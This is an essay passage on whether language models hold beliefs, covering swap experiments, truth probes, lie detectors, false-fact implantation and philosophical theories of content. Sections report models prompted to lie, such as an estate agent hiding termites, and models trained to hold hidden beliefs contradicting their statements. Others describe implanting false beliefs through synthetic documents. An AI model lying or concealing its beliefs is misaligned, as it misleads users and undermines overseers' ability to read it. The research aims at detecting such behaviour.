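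The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" is strongly active in the model's middle layers. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. If the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn the activation vector (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2). The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

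Across 50 two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. The earlier effect is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

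Gurnee and colleagues separately estimated how the model represents each intermediate concept by averaging its activations over different prompts that implied the concept. Only about 10% to 15% of the variance in this estimate lay along lens directions. Swapping that part redirected the answer in 61% of trials on 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they prevented the rest from affecting the lens directions, swapping it redirected the answer in only 6% of trials. A probe could therefore read the concept from activity that has little to do with the model's conclusion.

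### One state and several conclusions

The spider experiment changes only one conclusion per prompt. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts asking for the country's capital, main language and continent. The same swap changed the model's answers to China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

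Unlike the parrot, the model has a single state that leads to different conclusions depending on the question, and changing that state changes each conclusion appropriately. The step from a particular country to its capital may still be content-specific, because the model had to learn each capital separately. The ability to answer different questions about whichever country the state indicates looks more general. The success rate shows that the method captures this ability only part of the time.

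Another experiment compares inference with mere response in the same model. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name its language. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations while the model processed different questions about the passage.

| Task | Normal output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
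| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Is there a change of language partway through? (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages. In every task the model responds to the fact that the text is Spanish. When it has to name the language or infer something from it, the model depends on the state that the researchers changed, but it doesn't when it only has to continue the text or detect an intruding sentence.

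A second version of the experiment used line length. When the model was only continuing a passage, it broke lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping numbers had no effect. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked which letter the number starts with, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". In that last case the model never wrote the number, so it must have used a count, or something close to one, as a step towards the letter.

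Part of Brandom's contrast therefore also appears within a single network. Continuing in Spanish resembles what the parrot does, while naming the old currency requires using the fact that the text is in Spanish as a premise. Gurnee and colleagues compare the second kind of processing to conscious access in people, but the evidence about inference doesn't depend on that comparison.

The experiments don't show that the model represents a complete proposition. The lens produces a list of words, and as the paper acknowledges, a list with *spider*, *legs* and *eight* doesn't show how the model joins them. *Spanish* may stand for "this passage is in Spanish" because there is only one passage, just as the photograph supplies the "here" for the cat unit. A harder test would use one Spanish passage and one German one, and check whether researchers can change the language the model assigns to the first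 without affecting its conclusions about the second.

Ordinary test scores can fail to reflect any of this. When the researchers erased the ten strongest lens directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to produce, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the most extensive version of the erasure, but scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text is positive or negative hardly changed.

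### Learning a fact in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on a fact stated in one direction can fail to infer it in the other. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to produce his name than a random one. The group also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often couldn't say who her son was.

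"Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* is by Hawthorne" are true in exactly the same circumstances. A model that can produce only one of them seems to have learned which words follow a name rather than the fact, which makes this the clearest case of association without inference among the results here.

However, the failure occurs with facts stored in the model's weights. When the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can answer in both directions. The same model can therefore draw a conclusion from content it is currently processing but fail to draw it from content stored during training. People have a milder version of the problem. For example, they find it much easier to say which letter comes after Q than which comes before it.

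Later work found ways to reduce the failure. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) largely removed it in their tests by adding reversed versions of the training text. But this trains the model on the missing direction, so it doesn't show that the model infers one direction from the other. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) had a model draw conclusions from facts in its prompt and then added those conclusions to the training data, which also helped. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025) suggested that the cause is a failure of binding, in which a model learns separate representations of the same thing as the subject of a fact and as its object. If they are right, the model has no premise about a single composer that it could reason from in either direction.

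### Edited and implanted facts

Changing a fact in a model's weights tests stored beliefs more directly, because a person who changes one belief usually changes others with it. Someone who learns that Jack is Johnny Depp's son should conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) built a test of 5,000 edits with consequences like this one. The leading editing methods often changed the target fact but failed to change the related facts consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. These edits to the weights seem to replace one response without giving the model a new premise to reason from.

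Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. They compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and training the model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

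One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Besides asking about cakes, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked it to estimate roughly how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

Both the prompt and the documents usually led to responses that fitted the false fact, even several inferential steps away from it. In one case, the claim about gravity affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

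Even where training on the documents succeeded, the model may have read about some of the claim's consequences instead of inferring them from a new belief. The researchers generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and that description could include its implications. Training on paraphrases of the description produced less general results than training on varied documents, so the variety of what the model read mattered. The gravity case is more persuasive evidence of inference if no document mentioned finding planets. A better test would remove every document that mentions a chosen consequence and then check for that consequence.

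The prompt avoids this difficulty because it leaves the weights unchanged and the model has to apply a claim it has only just read. This gives better evidence of inference, as long as the prompt doesn't list the conclusions, but worse evidence of belief. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up. The model trained on documents usually defended its claim, even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In a related test with another model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference to the implanted claims.

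*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the two methods by training models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting an unmodified model, but the claims still held up less well under repeated objections than those implanted through documents.

Even the documents didn't produce a consistent belief about gravity. The model used the false law as a premise when solving physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text based on that law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. For Davidson, a belief depends on a large network of others, and the false law conflicts with much of what the model has learned about physics.

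Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on a model's activations for ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. It did the same for claims given in the prompt, including ones that a model would abandon in an argument. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. This test caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the plausible claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A difference in activations does not necessarily indicate disbelief, because the artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have detected instead.

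## Testing for states that mark statements as true

The probe that Slocum and colleagues tried on implanted claims belongs to a family of methods that look for truth inside language models. Researchers give a model true and false sentences, record its activations, and look for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which the two kinds of sentence separate. Finding one shows that the model's states differ between the two kinds of sentence, but not that the model believes the true ones and rejects the false ones. While it reads "Penguins can fly", a model might represent that penguins can fly without any part of it treating this as a fact. To believe it, the model would also need a state that marks the content as true, and the rest of the model would have to rely on that mark.

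### Learning from labelled sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 statements on six topics, each labelled true or false. One false statement was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They recorded the activations of a large language model (LLM) at the end of each statement, when it had processed the whole sentence. Their probe was a small network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject, and its accuracy was fairly impressive.

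Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and layer. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The original training sentences contained hardly any negations, so in a second version they added 550 negated statements about companies, along with the affirmative statements about science.

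| Layer | Affirmative science statements (%) | Negated ones, original training (%) | Negated ones, extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the affirmative one, so it would score about 18%. The probes with the original training scored between 18% and 50%, so they may have been responding partly to the claim inside the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

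### Searching without labels

Labels also come from people, who don't know the answer to every question and are sometimes wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to find truth without labels by looking for a feature that follows the same logical rules as truth.

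For a question like "Are cats mammals?", they make one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of them is true. A probe p turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

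The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. But a probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text. The second term measures confidence, and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could make it zero by assigning 0 to both texts.

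| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent, but the probe could lower its loss by moving them to 1 and 0. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training therefore pushes the probe to extremes however unsure the model is, so its outputs can't measure the model's degree of confidence. Swapping the two probabilities also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever reading was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

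On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt to one model, UnifiedQA, began with several questions answered wrongly, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This suggests that the method wasn't simply detecting the answer the model was about to give.

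### What else gets a perfect score

A probe can reduce this loss to zero without detecting truth. Suppose it outputs 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No". The consistency term is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 and the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0. This probe would mark as true both the claim that cats are mammals and the claim that 22 + 59 = 237.

Burns and colleagues anticipated this. Before training the probe, they subtract the average activation vector of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's vector, then do the same for the "No" texts. Their probe is linear. It computes a score, w·a + b, and maps it into the range from 0 to 1. After the subtraction, the activation vector a averages zero in both groups, so the average score is b in both. The score therefore can't be high for every "Yes" text and low for every "No" text.

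The same step failed for Levinstein and Herrmann, who used plain sentences and their negations as the pairs. In the last layer, their probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was 55%. The step may have failed because the probe had a hidden layer. Subtracting averages leaves other differences between the groups, such as which activations tend to rise together, and a non-linear probe can use those. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation would probably work, but they doubt that it would save the approach.

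Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give a general reason for that doubt. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss on every question. For "Are cats reptiles?", h is 1, so the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". For a question about arithmetic, h is 0, so it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". Subtracting averages does not rule out this probe, because it gives 1 to some "Yes" texts and 0 to others, just as a truth probe would.

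This proves that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can compute them. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The label-free probes classified only 50% of the reviews correctly, and in a substantial number of training runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about the reviews, but it was no longer what stood out most.

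In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film instead of what the review said. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's sentence, rather than an opinion. In another experiment, Alice stated no opinion about the text, but the prompt explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the answer she would give.

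Adding more logical constraints to the loss would probably rule out "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues expect that Alice would be harder to rule out. A model can predict internet text better if it tracks what different people and groups believe, and a consistent person's beliefs would pass any consistency test that the model's own beliefs would pass.

### Truth directions and negation

Using labels partly solves the problem with negation. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on types of statement not in its training data. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones.

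Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this pattern with two directions instead of one. They approximate a statement's activation vector as μ + τt_G + τpt_P, where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True statements score higher than false ones along the general truth direction t_G, whether or not they are negated. Along t_P, the true statements score higher only if they are affirmative, and among negated statements the false ones score higher.

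A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will find the direction that separates the true ones from the false ones, which is (1, 2) up to scaling.

| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −5 |
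| Paris is not in Italy (true) | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and misclassifies both negated ones. If t_P had the same length as t_G, both negated statements would score zero. Bürger and colleagues saw something closer to this in the model LLaMA3-8B, where true and false negated statements overlapped along the affirmative direction.

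The general direction separated true statements from false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.98 for both affirmative and negated statements. A classifier based on it was 94% accurate on topics not in its training data, about the same as an ordinary linear probe trained on both kinds of statement. It also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to German translations. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from several families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

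They also tested the classifier on lies. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, the classifier was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear probe. This is impressive given that it was trained only on simple factual sentences. But the scenario is fictional, and "I don't know of any bug issues" is a lie only within it. The direction seems to respond to whether a sentence fits the situation the text describes. It is therefore more than a record of memorised facts, but it is also harder to interpret as marking what the model takes to be true of the real world.

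Another result also counts against a single mark of truth. After removing both directions, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, using features that worked only for that topic. They also didn't alter the activations along the two directions to see how the model's output would change, which they list as future work. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, but no direct evidence that the model uses this distinction.

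### Where truth directions come from and where they fail

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way that training to predict text could produce a truth direction. They trained a very small transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models fitted the same pattern.

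If truth directions in large models arise this way, they are useful because they indicate what kind of text the model is reading. On a theory that ties content to function, the state might then mean either that the statement is true or that the writer is reliable. When a reliable writer makes a mistake, only the second is the case. A probe's accuracy on a list of separate sentences can't show which of the two the state tracks.

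Newer tests of how far truth probes generalise are mostly discouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests the probes on altered versions of the statements and concludes in its subtitle that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance". *Did you lie?* (Cooney 2026) compares four lie detectors, two of them probes on activations, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, so size alone doesn't make the detectors fail.

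The harder test used 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to other tasks. Both probes became much less accurate on these models, as did a detector based on the models' output probabilities. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across the two classes. It did well partly because Cooney's checks favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

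### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards, of which accuracy is only one. The others are coherence, uniformity and use. They also ran the negation tests, and their proposal is partly a diagnosis of what went wrong with the earlier probes.

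**Accuracy** requires that the state mark mostly true statements as true, on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers, because beliefs should help explain the model's success. If a state were usually wrong and its errors didn't affect performance, calling it a belief would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text. This is fairer to a model trained on many false statements, but reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy.

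Testing accuracy requires sentences that are indisputably true or false, which excludes "Humans have free will" and many claims in economics. Among the remaining sentences, many other properties coincide with truth. A state that marked sentences as "true and easily checked" or "true and believed by most Westerners" would classify every test sentence correctly. We would discover the difference only by testing obscure or unpopular statements, where we would most like to know what the model represents as true.

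**Coherence** requires a model's marks to be logically consistent with one another. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and it should give the same mark to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also be able to mark compound sentences made from sentences it can already mark. Otherwise there is no good answer to what the model believes. Coherence has a practical advantage over accuracy because researchers can test it without knowing whether each statement is true. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which.

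But coherence isn't enough to identify belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a state that marks what is true in another possible world. In a fully described world where Paris is in Germany, every statement is true or false and no two truths conflict, so this state would pass every logical test. They also list "believed by most Westerners", which passes these tests less easily than they suggest. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of the three believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Testing pairs of statements and denials wouldn't reveal this, but testing conjunctions might.

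**Uniformity** means that the model marks truth the same way for every subject, so that researchers can decode sentences about cities and sentences about job applicants by the same method. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is for our benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't read them in any area where we didn't already have the answers. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found is some evidence of uniformity, though the leftover features for cities are some evidence against it. Meeting this standard alone establishes very little, because a state that registers the word "not" can also work the same way for every subject.

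**Use** requires that the model rely on the mark as it would rely on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing every tip. The forecasts depend on what the uncle says, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. A probe could likewise extract correct answers that the model doesn't believe or act on, because the probe is trained to give the right answer, not to report whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

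Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses such a state by asking it whether a statement was true or false, shifting its activations along their candidate direction, and checking whether it became more likely to give the opposite answer. Such a change is evidence that the state affects the model's answers, but a state meaning "the expected answer here is 'true'" would also pass this test. An example from Herrmann and Levinstein suggests a better test, which doesn't ask the model about truth. A user is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it has used the state as a premise.

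A state's influence on a model's output is also poor evidence, by itself, that the state is a belief. Plenty of states that aren't beliefs influence the output, such as one that registers how formal the user's writing is. And we often can't predict what a belief should lead a model to do, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help an honest model to inform people and a dishonest one to mislead them.

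A state that met all four standards would be a much better candidate than one picked out only by a probe's accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no such state, in which case they think describing the models as having beliefs wouldn't be very useful. Even a state that met all four could mark something other than truth. Suppose a model marks whatever would be stated as fact in a good encyclopedia, and uses those marks to answer questions and give advice. This state could be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. It would differ from a mark of truth only where the encyclopedia was wrong, so researchers would have to test those cases to tell the two apart.

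### Whether truth is what the state is for

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief only if its standard of correctness is truth, which none of these tests measures. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's states represent the world, but say that different kinds of state have different standards. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because you aren't, but if you *believe* that you are, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives you more confidence in the kitchen.

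They then argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states with this standard. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the text, so the only standard it sets for the model's states is whether they help with that. The model may well build up a picture of the world along the way, but a simpler, inaccurate picture would meet training's standard if it led to better predictions. On this argument, such a model could accurately represent that Paris is in France without believing it.

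One could reply, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue, that tracking the truth can help a model predict text. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it often does, but answer that this makes truth useful to the model's states without making it the standard for them. This answer may also rule out human beliefs. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, which a comforting falsehood sometimes aids, but we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs. A defender of the argument needs to explain how truth became the standard for our states even though it is only a means to survival and reproduction, and why the same couldn't happen in a network.

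Hofweber and colleagues allow that some language models may have beliefs. They appeal, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do for reference, to fine-tuning on people's ratings, which can reward an answer for being true. States that this training preserves because they make answers truthful could acquire truth as their standard.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the same activations could amount to belief in one model and not in another. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of truth directions in LLaMA3-8B before and after its further training. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, only the later version could be marking things as true the way a believer does, and a probe that works equally well on both versions can't detect the difference.

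### Believing and playing a part

People can also represent a proposition, reason from it, and act on what they infer, without believing it. A novelist may infer that her detective can't have caught the 9.15 because the line is flooded, and rewrite a chapter as a result. We know she doesn't believe the line is flooded because she still takes that train to work.

Language models are often in the novelist's position, since they can continue a text by almost any kind of writer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions while playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. People reviewed the resulting 8,916 responses. A probe should flag the character's falsehoods if it detects what the model itself takes to be true, but not if it tracks what the character believes.

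Von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, tested eight probes, many of which failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The probes did especially badly when the same character gave both the correct and incorrect answers, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which kind of character was speaking. The researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties.

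Better data might produce a probe that tracks the facts whatever role the model is playing. To show that the model *believes* what the probe marks as true, researchers would still need to find that it relies on those marks after the role-play ends. They could have a model play someone who thinks that bleach cures colds, then end the role-play and ask it for advice about a sick child. If changing the marked state changes the advice, the model is treating the claim about bleach much as the novelist treats the flood. A model may also have no settled view behind its characters, in which case even a perfect probe could not find a belief.

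## Whether there is a fact about content to find

In all the tests so far, researchers look for a state inside the network and try to find out what it represents. Some philosophers think this is the wrong place to look, because beliefs belong to whole systems. Others think talk of content is only a convenient way to describe a mechanism, or that detectors like the cat unit have no content.

### Making sense of the whole system

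In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes and means from the stranger's behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers describes a third version for AI systems, in which the known facts are a network's weights, activations, history and relevant surroundings.

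Karl's choice of words depends on what they mean and what he believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. If he says "Es regnet" during a shower, he may mean that it is raining and believe it, or he may mean that it is snowing and be wrong about the weather. Under the principle of charity, Davidson's interpreter assumes that Karl is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which makes "it is raining" the better translation. Once the interpreter has translated enough sentences, they can also identify Karl's mistakes. Davidson holds that a creature that no charitable interpretation fitted would have no beliefs, so he doesn't treat charity as a guess that might turn out to be false.

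Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to animals and machines in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We treat the system as rational, work out what it should believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If such predictions succeed reliably in varied situations, the system has those beliefs and desires. In an earlier example of his, a programmer complains that a rival's chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early. That description predicts the program's play well, although no part of the program stores such a rule. On this view, a system may believe a proposition even if we find no inner state corresponding to it.

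In 1981, Ned Block objected with the example of a machine that holds conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Its behaviour would fit a charitable interpretation, but most people would deny that it thinks about what it is saying. A follower of Lewis can answer that the machine's internal workings count as evidence too. On this view, the experiments on networks still matter, but as evidence for or against an interpretation of the whole system.

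*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also moves the focus away from parts, but doesn't rely on charity. It argues that what these models represent belongs largely to the whole model and doesn't divide into stable local representations. The results on binding and two-step recall count against a strong version of this claim, because swapping one local state often changed the answers in the expected way.

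### Several interpretations that fit

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that charity rules out too few interpretations. Following W. V. Quine and Davidson, it notes that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of the same system.

This can happen when beliefs and desires trade off against each other. Suppose a network controls a cat flap. Keeping the flap closed has a value of zero, so the network opens it when opening has a positive expected value. If p is the probability it gives to the animal being a cat, the expected value of opening is p × (value of letting in a cat) + (1 − p) × (value of letting in a dog).

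| | Interpretation A | Interpretation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the animal is a cat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of letting in a cat | 1 | 1.6 |
| Value of letting in a dog | −2 | −0.8 |
| Expected value of opening | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On interpretation A, the network is fairly sure it sees a cat and strongly dislikes letting in dogs. On interpretation B, it has no idea which animal it sees but minds letting in dogs less. If the odds of a cat on B are a quarter of those on A for every animal, both interpretations predict the same decisions about opening the flap.

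We could separate A from B by assuming that some reward is worth the same to the network whichever animal is there. A network that fits A would rather bet that reward on a cat than on a dog, while one that fits B would have no preference. But this adds an assumption about what the network values. According to the abstract, we must either give up interpretationism or justify strict constraints of this general kind.

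Evidence from inside the network could supply some constraints. If one state affects both the flap and a separate display of the animal's name, and altering the state changes both appropriately, it is simpler to give the state the same content in both roles. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Shea argues that if a system is an agent, its representations must be coherent in some sense and it must have a mechanism for keeping them coherent. He suggests that even people who believe in real inner representations should sometimes attribute them to an agent all together instead of one by one. Neither constraint guarantees a single answer, but all the facts together might still settle content that behaviour alone leaves open.

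### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan accepts that there are inner states but denies that their everyday content helps explain anything. On her account, a theory of vision describes what function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which features of the normal environment go with which inner states. For example, one mechanism in early vision computes how sharply light intensity changes across an image. In the normal environment, sharp changes often occur at the edges of objects, so computing them helps an animal find edges.

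Egan thinks this already explains the animal's success. Saying that the mechanism "represents an edge" is a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain. The gloss also lets us call some of the mechanism's responses accurate and others mistaken, but only relative to that gloss. The same state could have had a different content or no content at all.

On this view, we may describe the frog's state as meaning *fly* when explaining the frog's role among other species, *food* when explaining how it survives, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how it catches prey. Because these descriptions serve different purposes, Egan doesn't need to decide which one is correct. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know why a dog got through the cat flap could gloss the unit as *cat*, while someone debugging its response to pixels could gloss it as *cat-like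 pattern*.

In the comments on Egan's summary, a reader called Wolfgang objected that we can't identify the relevant correlations without first describing what the system does, for example as "catching prey", and that such a description is already an interpretation. Egan answered that the thing to be explained may involve meaning even if the explanation doesn't. This seems right but incomplete. We can ask why a calculator gives correct sums and get an answer entirely about circuits, but to explain why the outputs are correct, that answer must at least relate the circuits to numbers. Egan allows this, since her theory includes mathematical contents such as numbers and vectors. She treats them as a consequence of describing the mechanism as a computation and sees little point in asking whether the states really represent them.

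### Responding without representing

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further. They accept that an animal's inner states reliably vary with its surroundings, but deny that such covariation is ever content. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings are not true or false. A stronger correlation would make them a better guide to the tree's age without making them correct or incorrect. Hutto and Myin think that basic minds engage with their surroundings directly, without inner descriptions, and that content comes only with shared practices such as language.

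On theories that ground content in function, covariation isn't enough for content, and the standard of correctness comes from what evolution or training favoured. Hutto and Myin reply that this standard gives a state something it is supposed to respond to, but doesn't make the state a claim about that thing. On their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed, as a heart fails when it misses a beat, but the frog need not have represented anything falsely. It is hard to show that they are wrong about the cat unit in a plain classifier, because we can describe all its errors as failures to respond as it should. They have more to explain when a state combines with different questions to produce different answers. They could say that the language model acquired contents from the human practice of using language, but they would have to explain what taking part in that practice requires.

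Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) also reject the idea that neural networks encode representations of external things. They propose to understand deep learning by relating its mechanisms to descriptions of first-person experience, an approach they call computational phenomenology.

Phillip Kieval's 2026 chapter *Representation Learning Without Representationalism* gives a non-representational account of deep learning models in scientific practice. "Representation learning" is the usual name in machine learning for training networks to produce useful intermediate activations. Giunti and Garavaglia cite Kieval's warning that the technique's success doesn't directly support the philosophical view that networks represent things.

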